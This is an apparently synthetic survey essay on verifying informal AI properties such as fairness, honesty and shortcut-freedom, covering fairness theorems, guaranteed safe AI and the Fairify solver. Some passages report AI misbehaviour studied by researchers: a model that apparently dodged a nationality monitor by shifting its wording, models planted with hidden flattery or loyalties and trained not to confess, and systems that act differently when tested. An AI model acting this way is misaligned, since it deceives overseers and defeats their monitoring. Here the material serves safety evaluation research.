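# Checking AI properties that cannot be written down as formal specifications

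## Properties without a formal specification, and three ways to check them

A loan-scoring model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, outstanding debt and past late payments, to estimate how likely that person is to repay. Banks train such models on records of earlier borrowers and check their accuracy by comparing the estimates with what borrowers later did. Checking fairness is harder because the records don't show what a fair estimate would be. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) observes that the usual performance measures require only predictions and correct labels, and that a good score on them gives little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race.

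Fairness is an informal property, meaning a quality that people want in a system but have no agreed formula for. Honesty and reaching an answer for the right reasons are others. Someone worried about the loan model could read an explanation of why it turned an applicant down, use a program to prove a mathematical statement about the model, or send it pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores. It is much less clear which real defects each method catches or misses, and how anyone would find out.

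### What a proof needs

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a mathematically exact statement for every input in a stated range, or finding an input that violates it. Chip designers use it routinely. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, $S$, a model of its environment, $E$, and the property to verify, $\Phi$. The verifier outputs "yes" if $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$ and "no" otherwise. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete case that violates the property.

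For the loan model, $S$ is the trained network, a fixed function $f$ with known weights. $E$ is the set of applications that could arrive, which excludes negative incomes and a thirty-year credit history for someone aged twenty-five. $\Phi$ is the formal specification, the exact statement of what the model must do. One candidate is that the applicant's recorded sex never affects the score:

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in E \text{ that differ only in recorded sex.}$$

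The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) include fairness and robustness among the properties that can be formalised. Fairness here means that the network ignores sensitive features when it assigns credit or jobs. Robustness means that small changes to an image do not entirely change how the network classifies it.

Much of what people want from a learned model is hard to verify this way. Bollig's example is a classifier of animal pictures. To prove it correct, somebody would first have to write down which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need a neural network. Seshia and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They leave the learned part unspecified and instead specify that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from every object. This works because distance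 can be measured whichever component fails. It helps little with the loan model, because the goal of the whole system is fair lending, which nobody could write down as a specification. $S$ and $E$ are also hard to specify (nobody can list every relevant variable of a rush-hour street), but without $\Phi$ there is no statement to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes a "specification bottleneck", in which safety requirements for physical systems with learned components are rarely available as complete formal specifications.

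*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) describes the common practice of writing partial specifications, which state conditions that a correct system must meet but don't claim to be sufficient. A proxy specification is a formula that people check in place of an informal property and that covers only part of it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses list sorting to show that an incorrect program can satisfy such a specification. If the specification requires the output to be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The formula about recorded sex has the same weakness. A model that refuses everybody satisfies it, and so does a model that ignores the sex field but marks down anyone with a career break about as long as a maternity leave.

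### The argument from incompleteness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) base their case for explanations on this gap. They concede that many systems, such as machines that sort mail by postcode and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long study and use have given people grounds to trust the system. They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Something that matters is then missing from both the objective the model optimises and the score people use to evaluate it, so a better score is not evidence that the model handles it well.

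They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. In the loan case, a bank with records of only three hundred self-employed borrowers can compute an error bar for its uncertain estimate of that group, but it has no error bar for career breaks if nobody there has thought about them. Their own examples of incompleteness include a person who wants a "fair" classifier for loan approval but whose notion of fairness is too abstract to encode completely, and a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug.

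Doshi-Velez and Kim remark that researchers on fairness and privacy had already formalised their criteria, and that rigorous work had followed without any need for explanations. Yet they also name fairness among the qualities that explanations can help people assess. These remarks are consistent if the formulas cover only part of fairness. A developer can encode protection for listed groups and still miss a bias that nobody considered beforehand.

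A year earlier, Lipton had similarly argued that people demand explanations when the formal objective differs from the real goal. In hiring, for example, an employer wants productivity, ethics and legality but can directly optimise only productivity. Both papers make a good case that a formula alone is sometimes not enough, but neither shows that explanations make up for what it leaves out. An explanation can do that only if it is true of the model and the reader notices what is wrong with the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly judged explanations by the standard "you'll know it when you see it".

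### Fairness, honesty and the absence of shortcuts

Researchers can measure height fairly directly with a ruler, but they have to infer socioeconomic status from income, education or occupation, which involves making assumptions. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that fairness must also be inferred, and that it is harder to measure because people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Computer scientists have proposed competing formulas for fairness, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that the disagreement over them is fundamentally about values. The law doesn't provide a fixed definition either. One long-standing test in the United States is disparate impact, under which a rule that looks neutral can still be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without good reason. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*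 (Berry, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims, in line with other federal agencies. In October, two civil-society groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for narrowing its fair-lending rules, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents the plaintiffs.

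Honesty depends on what a speaker believes, so a list of true facts is not enough to check it. A language model can write something false because its training data were wrong, because a user asked it to play a character, or because it is trying to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Applying that label requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They discuss an experiment in which one copy of a language model summarises a loan application and another copy decides on the basis of the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language.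 This may be a plan to hide something or a trained habit with no plan behind it. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit and think that only further investigation could settle the matter. Even a narrower target, such as statements the model "believes" to be false, requires claims about its beliefs.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but has no proper connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their effect, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. This definition is closer to testable, though it doesn't specify which harder conditions count. In some tasks, a shortcut is easy to identify. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another is plainly using a shortcut if it answers after reading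 only one of them. Credit scoring is less clear. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which does nothing for their ability to repay. But the ratio is informative about many applicants, so whether a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut is a matter of judgement.

### What goes in, what comes out and who judges

Inspecting explanations means examining an account of why a model behaved as it did, usually in a single decision. The account may be a heat map over an image, a list of the inputs that weighed most (feature attribution), a written reason, or a description of activity inside the network. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, can also serve as an explanation. A person then judges whether the reasons are acceptable. A loan officer might object on seeing that the applicant's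 postcode weighed most in a refusal. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that when an explanation looks odd, a single look cannot show whether the model is defective or the explanation method failed. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that explanations should make claims that a test could refute. "Refused because of the postcode" is such a claim if it implies that a different postcode would have changed the result.

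A formal verifier is a program that takes the network's weights, a description of the permitted inputs and a formula, and returns a proof or a counterexample. On a large network, it may run out of time before returning either. The check itself involves no human judgement, but people need judgement to choose the formula and may need it again to interpret the result. For example, if the formula requires equal scores for applicants who differ only in sex, a model that gives two such applicants 0.712 and 0.713 violates it, and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

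Behavioural tests run the model on chosen inputs, and a person, a fixed rule or another model judges the outputs. In a paired-input test, the tester changes one thing in the input and measures whether the output changes, for instance by sending the same loan application under two different names. Behavioural tests require only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box methods also use the weights or the internal activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Choosing what to change in a paired-input test requires judgement, because a new first name can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different ethnicity. The results cover only the inputs tested, so even if ten thousand pairs of applications show no difference, the next pair may show one.

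### Misses, false alarms and planted defects

A method can fail to report a real defect (a miss) or report one that does not exist (a false alarm). Suppose an auditor gives the bank a list of four problems with its loan model. The bank can investigate each one to estimate how many are false alarms. It has no comparable way to count the misses, because that would require a complete list of the model's defects, which the bank does not have.

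The ground-truth problem is that researchers can score a method only where they know the defect by other means. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that the true working mechanism of a model trained on natural data is rarely available, and that uncovering it is arguably the purpose of explanation methods. The problem is worse for informal properties, because people may disagree about whether a mechanism is a defect even when they fully understand it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels against which to validate a measurement.

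To test a method for finding faults, researchers deliberately put a fault into a model, usually by training, so that they know the right answer in advance. This fault is called a planted defect. Researchers can also alter a dataset so that a model must follow a particular rule to do well on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes another option, which is to compile a simple program directly into a network's weights.

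Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, offer a clear example of the design. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made three flawed copies of each by adding a function to its output:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

The output $f(x)$ is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the event's probability to the probability of its absence. One kind of flaw set $\delta = -1$ for patients who met two or three conditions, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The auditor, a language model, could only query the predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before any run. For this kind of flaw, a report counted as a find if the shift it gave was $-0.5$ or lower and at least half of the patients in the reported and planted groups combined were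 in both. A model trained on real patients also has irregularities that nobody planted, so a report that does not match the planted flaw may still be correct, and planting alone does not yield a count of false alarms. Liu and Yang's program therefore also checked the other reports against the model where it could.

The scoring is looser with language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in them, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Some models were trained on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, and all were then trained not to confess. An investigator, itself a language model, questions each model and makes ten guesses about what was planted. The run succeeds if any guess is right, even if the other nine are wrong, so the score counts misses but not false alarms.

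Studies that plant a behaviour in a model implicitly assume that the altered model represents deployed ones, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism*. They ask that an altered model show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and produce text and internal activity with no obvious trace of the alteration. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores will carry over only if training has not made the behaviour unrealistically easy to read. Honesty raises a special difficulty because, as Smith and colleagues note, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) shapes what a model does rather than what it believes. A researcher who tries to plant a belief must therefore check that the model holds it, using the same uncertain methods that apply to any other model.

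### What each kind of study can show

A mathematical argument can show that a formula leaves something out, or that two demands cannot both hold, for every model that meets its premises, but not how often the problem arises in practice. A proof about a trained network covers every input in the stated range, including inputs no tester would think of. It does not cover any part of the informal property that the formula omits, and it no longer applies if someone retrains the network.

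Controlled experiments let researchers count misses and, with some extra work, false alarms. Researchers can give explanations to one group of people and not to another, or try several methods on the same planted defect. The error rates they produce are measured on defects that somebody chose and knew how to install. Tests of unmodified models avoid that artificiality. If a paired-input test shows that a model scores the same application differently under two names, it has found behavior that nobody planted for the test. When such a test finds nothing, the model may be sound or the test may be too weak, and the result alone cannot show which.

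Case reports describe defects found in published or deployed systems. They are the best evidence that a kind of defect occurs and does harm outside the laboratory, and they often record how people found it, whether through a complaint, an outside audit or a chance look at the data. They cannot be used to estimate a detection rate because they omit the defects that nobody has found.

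## Mathematical and conceptual arguments: what a formula leaves out

The rule that an applicant's recorded sex must never affect a loan decision is a case of individual fairness. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, define the property for any list of protected attributes, so that a solver can check it on a trained network. Let $A$ be all the attributes on the application form and $P$ the protected ones, such as race and sex. A model $M$ is individually fair if no pair of possible inputs $x$ and $x'$ meets all three of these conditions:

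$$x_i = x'_i \ \text{ for all } i \in A \setminus P, \qquad x_j \neq x'_j \ \text{ for some } j \in P, \qquad M(x) \neq M(x').$$

In other words, two applicants who match on everything except protected attributes always get the same decision.

### Tolerances and postcodes

Exact matches are a narrow test, so Biswas and Rajan also give a relaxed version, $\epsilon$-fairness. It replaces $x_i = x'_i$ with $|x_i - x'_i| \le \epsilon_i$, so two applicants can count as similar even if their ages differ by, say, five years. This is a stricter requirement because the model must give matching outputs for more pairs.

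The tolerance makes the formula much stricter than it may seem. Suppose sex is the only protected attribute and the tolerance on age is five years. A man of 40 must get the same decision as a woman of 41 whose application is otherwise identical, and she must get the same decision as a man of 41. The two men must therefore get the same decision, and repeating the step extends this to every age. The tolerance was meant to catch near-duplicates, but a model that satisfies the formula cannot use age at all. A tolerance of £100 on income rules out using income in the same way. If the cut-off is £30,000, the model refuses a man on £29,950 and approves a woman on £30,050, which is bias under the formula even if the model does not use sex.

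A third version, targeted fairness, restricts the check to part of the population. Biswas and Rajan's example is people with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales. Somebody has to supply the list $P$, the tolerances and the target before a solver can check any of these versions.

A lender's model might refuse everyone from the north of a town and approve everyone from the south. The application form records race, but the model doesn't use it. Two applicants who differ only in race have the same postcode, so they get the same decision, and a solver would correctly prove the model individually fair. But if 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in the north, the model refuses Black applicants four times as often. If people of both races also repay equally often in both districts, refusing applicants by district doesn't make the model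 more accurate.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) study rules that do not take a person's group as an input and warn that such rules can still be biased. Their model allows the extreme case in which members of different groups never share the same features. In that case, the formula for individual fairness would compare every real applicant with someone who does not exist.

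Adding postcode to $P$ would catch the lender. It would also stop a mortgage company from considering flood risk, and it would do nothing about a model that used the applicant's old school instead. Another option is counterfactual fairness, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits to Kusner and colleagues. Roughly, a decision is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the applicant been of another race and had everything that follows from race, including where they live, changed accordingly. This covers the postcode, but it needs a causal model of how race affects address, and people can disagree about that model as easily as about the list $P$.

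### Definitions that compare groups

Group definitions compare averages, which is how they can catch the postcode model. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out four of them for scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In the loan version below, $Y=1$ means that the applicant would default, $S$ is the risk score, $G$ is the group, and the lender refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold $t$. (A real lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it could only estimate some of these quantities.)

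| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of applicants refused | $P(S>t \mid G)$ |
| Error rate balance | Share of good payers refused, and share of defaulters approved | $P(S>t \mid Y=0, G)$ and $P(S\le t \mid Y=1, G)$ |
| Predictive parity | Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | $P(Y=1 \mid S>t, G)$ |
| Calibration | Share of applicants with a given score who would default | $P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G)$ for every $s$ |

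The postcode model fails two of the four standard definitions of fairness, statistical parity and error rate balance. The other two, predictive parity and calibration, do not detect its unfairness, because a refused applicant is exactly as likely to default in one group as in the other.

Biswas and Rajan prefer the individual definition of fairness because averages can also hide discrimination against individuals. If a model refuses ten women whom it would have approved as men, and ten men whom it would have approved as women, the refusal rates are equal and statistical parity holds.

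### Why the group definitions conflict

Chouldechova shows that predictive parity and error rate balance generally cannot both hold when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who default. The argument needs only counting. Take a group of $n$ applicants, of whom a share $p$ would default. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters the lender approves, so it correctly refuses $pn(1-\text{FNR})$ people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refusals that are correct, so for each correct refusal there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of mistaken refusals, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate:

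$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different $p$, their FPRs must differ, unless all of the model's refusals are correct, which makes the middle term zero. For example, two invented groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
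|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly refused | 400 | 160 |
| Mistakenly refused | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The lender is four times as likely to refuse a good payer from group A as one from group B. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep PPV at 0.8, but the equation then gives an FNR of 80%, which means approving 400 of the 500 defaulters. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by refusing another 120 good payers. The rates would then match, but PPV in group B would fall to 50% without helping anyone in group A.

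Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves, with no threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, in the strict sense that among people with a score of 0.3, 30% default. They also ask that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that good payers do too. Call these two averages $u$ and $v$. Calibration forces the average score of a whole group to equal its base rate, so

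$$pu + (1-p)v = p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{v}{1-u}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so $p$ must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $u=1$ and $v=0$. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, if defaulters have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, good payers must average 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers.

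Both papers responded to a public argument about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, but the conflict is older. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper also gives a version of the result that covers every pair among three families of definitions: equal score distributions across groups, equal score distributions across groups for people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. When base rates differ between groups, no score satisfies two of these unless it predicts the outcome perfectly or carries no information about it.

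### Whether fairness has no formula or too many

When base rates differ, these theorems rule out certain combinations of fairness conditions. They don't prove that fairness can't be formalised, and each condition is itself an exact formula that a program can check on a dataset. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way to settle the conflict, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* concludes that practitioners must choose which trade-offs to make in each setting.

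Fairness measures conflict less when groups have similar base rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing small gaps between groups, instead of none, yielded many models that were roughly fair by the supposedly incompatible measures. This is consistent with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. "Nearly" can include sizable differences. With base rates of 0.25 and 0.20, and PPV and FNR as before, the false positive rates are 6.7% and 5%, which a tolerance of two percentage points would allow. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the tolerance would have to be 15 points. Somebody still has to decide what gap is acceptable, because the theorems don't determine it.

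Two arguments go further than the advice to choose one criterion. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the standard group criteria all require parity between group averages, and argues that in some settings none of them may be morally appropriate. The 120 extra refusals in group B illustrate why parity can be the wrong requirement. This is a serious objection to the current formulas, but it leaves open whether someone could write a better one, such as one based on how much each group gains or loses from the decisions.

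The other argument is the theorem that gives Matsui Smola and Smola's paper its title. They consider a checklist of criteria, each of which requires the average of some function $c$ of people's features to be equal in groups $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a} c(x_i) = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j \in b} c(x_j),$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of people in the two groups.

Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between two groups' data as a vector $\delta$, in a space with enough dimensions to register any difference. Each fairness criterion is a direction in that space, and it holds when that direction is at right angles to $\delta$. If the groups differ at all, $\delta$ is not zero, and its own direction gives another criterion, which fails. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't help in general, because for any finite list there are groups that differ and still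 pass. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify fairness.

The mathematics is sound, but it proves less about fairness than that conclusion suggests. The criterion that fails depends only on the applicants' data, so it fails even for a lender that refuses everyone, because the groups still differ in, say, average age. Counting this as unfairness means treating every statistical difference between groups as unfair, which few people believe. A single formula can also cover infinitely many criteria. "Equal refusal rates at every threshold" does so in a few words, and Matsui Smola and Smola agree that it certifies equal score distributions. They also show that the worst remaining difference shrinks as a checklist includes more of the best-chosen criteria.

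The impossibility results support the claim that people must choose among formulas and defend the choice on other grounds. The stronger claim that no formula could ever capture fairness has to rest on the disagreement about values that Jacobs and Wallach describe, which a theorem can't settle.

### Honesty needs a term for belief

With fairness, the formulas at least refer to things a lender can record, such as race, postcode and repayment. Honesty is harder to write down. A first attempt might require everything a model asserts to be true:

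$$\text{for all questions } q \text{ and statements } s: \quad \mathrm{Asserts}(M,q,s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{True}(s).$$

A formula that tests honesty by checking whether statements are true can err in both directions. Suppose a bank's chat assistant learned from a leaflet that a loan costs 4% a year, and the bank has since raised the rate to 5%. If the assistant tells a customer 4%, the formula flags an honest mistake as dishonesty. Or suppose the assistant's records show an exit fee, but it tells the customer there is none in order to close the sale. If the bank scrapped the fee last week without the assistant knowing, the statement happens to be true and the formula misses the lie.

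Replacing $\mathrm{True}(s)$ with $\mathrm{Believes}(M,s)$ handles both cases, but nobody can look up the value of the new term. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the requirement that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult for a black box, and they expect similar problems with a requirement that it never lie. Experiments are needed to determine whether measurements of a model's internal activity can supply the missing value.

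Even with a perfect belief detector, the formula would be incomplete. Suppose a customer asks whether borrowers have been happy with a loan, and the assistant quotes only the three who were happiest. Everything it says is true, and it believes all of it, but the customer is misled. To rule this out, the formula would need terms for what the assistant is trying to achieve and what the customer will conclude. It would also need a rule for when a sentence counts as an assertion, since a model that writes dialogue for a fictional swindler isn't lying.

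Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification written in logic could use a trained network in place of a concept that nobody can define. A proof would then apply to the concept as the network had learned it. If the builders wanted the network to recognise what the AI being checked believes, but it had learned to recognise what most people believe, the proof would establish agreement with popular opinion.

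### Shortcuts need a list of forbidden cues

The natural formula for the absence of shortcuts has the same form as the one for individual fairness. Let $C$ be the set of cues that should not affect the output. The model passes if it gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in $C$. The check therefore depends on the choice of $C$, which cannot be determined from the data.

Suppose researchers build two classifiers to detect a leaf disease in photographs. In their collection, every diseased leaf has brown spots and lies on a laboratory bench, and every healthy leaf is spotless and hangs outdoors. One model relies on the spots and the other on the bench, so they give identical answers on every photograph in the collection, including those set aside for testing. A formula that refers only to those photographs, their labels and the model's answers is therefore true of both models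 or false of both. To distinguish them, the formula has to refer to spots or benches, and its writer has to know that the disease causes spots and has nothing to do with benches.

That case is easy because everybody knows what a bench is, but wet soil in the background is harder. If the disease is a fungus that thrives in waterlogged ground, wet soil helps predict which fields are at risk but is poor evidence about whether a particular leaf already has the disease. A plant pathologist can say which of the two questions the classifier is supposed to answer. New photographs of spotted leaves outdoors would distinguish the first two models, but only someone who already suspected that the benches mattered would think of taking them.

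Seshia and colleagues suggest specification mining, in which a program infers a likely specification from examples of behaviour, as an aid to testing learned components. From these photographs, the program could just as well infer that diseased leaves lie on benches. Even after someone has named the cue, expressing "differs only in the background" in terms of pixels requires a program that can find the leaf, and that program is probably another learned component without a specification.

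### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

People have argued most about specifying much broader properties, such as never harming anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI, with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The result may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. Seshia, who had earlier thought it might be impossible to specify some learned components, is one of the 17 authors.

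They first argue that testing is weak. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day. Tests also assume that deployment will resemble the test conditions, which fails if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Their case also includes a comparison with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and with better theory the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory in general, but it makes specification look easier than it is for AI, because everyone agrees on what it means for a bridge to collapse.

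Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. They accept that "harm" is vague, and that proxies for it may stop tracking it once a system optimises for them, which is known as Goodhart's law. (A lender that trains its model until the individual-fairness formula holds may get one that relies on postcodes instead.) Their remedies include conservative rules, which forbid some harmless actions to exclude the harmful ones, and AI systems that look for cases where two draft specifications disagree. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to train a system on a reward function, but it is weaker against methods in which people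 judge outputs case by case, since these don't need a definition.

Critics objected to both the world model and the specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued that the proposal only shifts the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson argued that proofs can cover only simplified models of physical systems, and that nobody should expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform people.

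Agustín Martínez Suñé replied to Dickson that the approach doesn't promise zero failures, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. This answers the complaint about certainty but doesn't help with vagueness, because a 1% limit on the probability of harm has no definite meaning until someone defines harm.

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, gave a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that a world model can be useful without being exact if it errs on the side of caution, for instance by guaranteeing only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She added that a specification doesn't have to capture all human preferences. It can rule out certain states of a particular system, or require only that a simpler backup controller can always recover from whatever the AI does. These are good answers for an electricity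 grid, but it is hard to see what a recoverable state would be for a lender that has been refusing the wrong people for years. Ammann concedes that natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety for chatbots "seems intractable".

One commenter, who had been at the workshop where the proposal took shape, found this frustrating. The commenter complained that advocates argue the proposal is feasible by talking about well-understood closed domains, but argue it is important by insisting that today's AI and its near successors need rigorous guarantees.

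An exchange about DNA synthesis machines shows what the two sides disagreed about. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answered that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A program can check that rule exactly because the hard judgement, whether the listed sequences are safe, is left to the board.

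The British research agency ARIA has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. In November 2025, its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a change of direction, with a formally verified firewall as the leading idea for a first demonstration. ARIA said it made the change because AI had advanced faster than expected, so the change is not evidence that the critics were right about specifications. By May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judged timely international agreement on such safeguards less likely and named cybersecurity as the programme's initial focus. She expects that as AI agents take over writing proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme has therefore also sought research on how the people affected by a system could deliberate over acceptable risks, including when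 their preferences conflict or are only partly known.

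## Formal proofs about trained networks

To check a trained network for individual fairness, a program uses two copies of the network, one for each applicant that the formula compares. It searches for two applicants who differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions, and it certifies the network if it proves that no such pair exists.

### How the search works

The program is often a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It takes a list of equations, inequalities and logical conditions, and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no values do. Here the list describes an unfair pair, so "satisfiable" means that the network violates the formula, and "unsatisfiable" certifies that the network is fair.

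An invented lender with a tiny network shows the steps. The inputs are income $x$, in thousands of pounds from 0 to 100, and a protected attribute $s$, which is 0 or 1. The network has two hidden neurons and approves anyone whose score $y$ is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x - 20 - 4s), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x - 60), \qquad y = h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 - 10.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU neuron is inactive when $z$ is zero or less, and outputs zero. Otherwise it is active and outputs $z$. Once the solver fixes every neuron's state, the network reduces to linear inequalities, which are easy to solve. But each neuron has two states, so each one doubles the number of cases. The two copies of the lender's network together have four neurons, which gives 16 cases. Two copies of a network with 100 neurons have up to $2^{200}$ cases, or about $10^{60}$. Solvers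 can discard many cases at once, but not nearly enough to offset that growth.

In one of the 16 cases, $h_1$ is active in both copies and $h_2$ is inactive in both. The score is then $x - 30$ for group 0 and $x - 34$ for group 1, so the signs differ for any income between 30 and 34. The solver can return an applicant with an income of £32,000, whom the lender approves in group 0 and refuses in group 1.

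Biswas and Rajan built Fairify, a tool that makes this search manageable by dividing the input range into boxes and simplifying the network separately in each. Suppose it divides the lender's incomes into bands of £20,000. In the lowest band, neither neuron can ever be active, so Fairify deletes both. Everyone then scores −10, and Fairify certifies the band as fair. In the next band, $h_2$ is always inactive, and the only neuron whose state is not fixed is $h_1$ in the copy for group 1. That leaves two cases instead of 16, and one of them contains the counterexample. In the three highest bands, the state of every neuron is fixed and the lender approves everyone.

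To find inactive neurons, Fairify computes the largest value that each neuron's input could reach. It multiplies each positive weight by the highest value of the incoming signal and each negative weight by the lowest, then adds the results. If the total is zero or less, the neuron can be removed. If the bound is too loose to show that a neuron is inactive, Fairify runs a small solver query about that neuron alone. Removing neurons by either method does not change the network's output for any input in the box.

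If the solver still runs out of time, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 simulated inputs and deletes neurons that were never active and look unlikely to become active. This step is riskier because it can change the network's behavior, so any certificate applies to the pruned version. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers could deploy that version instead.

### What Fairify found in 25 networks

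Biswas and Rajan tried Fairify on 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Sixteen came from notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science website, and the others from earlier research. The networks had no deliberately planted defects, but they were not models from a working bank.

| Dataset | What the networks predict | Protected attribute | Networks | Violations found in 30 minutes | After a longer run |
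|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Whether a client will take out a term deposit | Age | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a bad risk | Sex | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Adult Census | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Race | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The solver alone settled only one network, which had 45 neurons, even with 30 hours for each. Cutting the inputs into boxes without pruning the network did not help. Fairify did both and settled 19 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each, in every case by finding a violation. For the other six, Biswas and Rajan doubled the time limits and used smaller boxes, and found three more violations. They did not certify any network as a whole.

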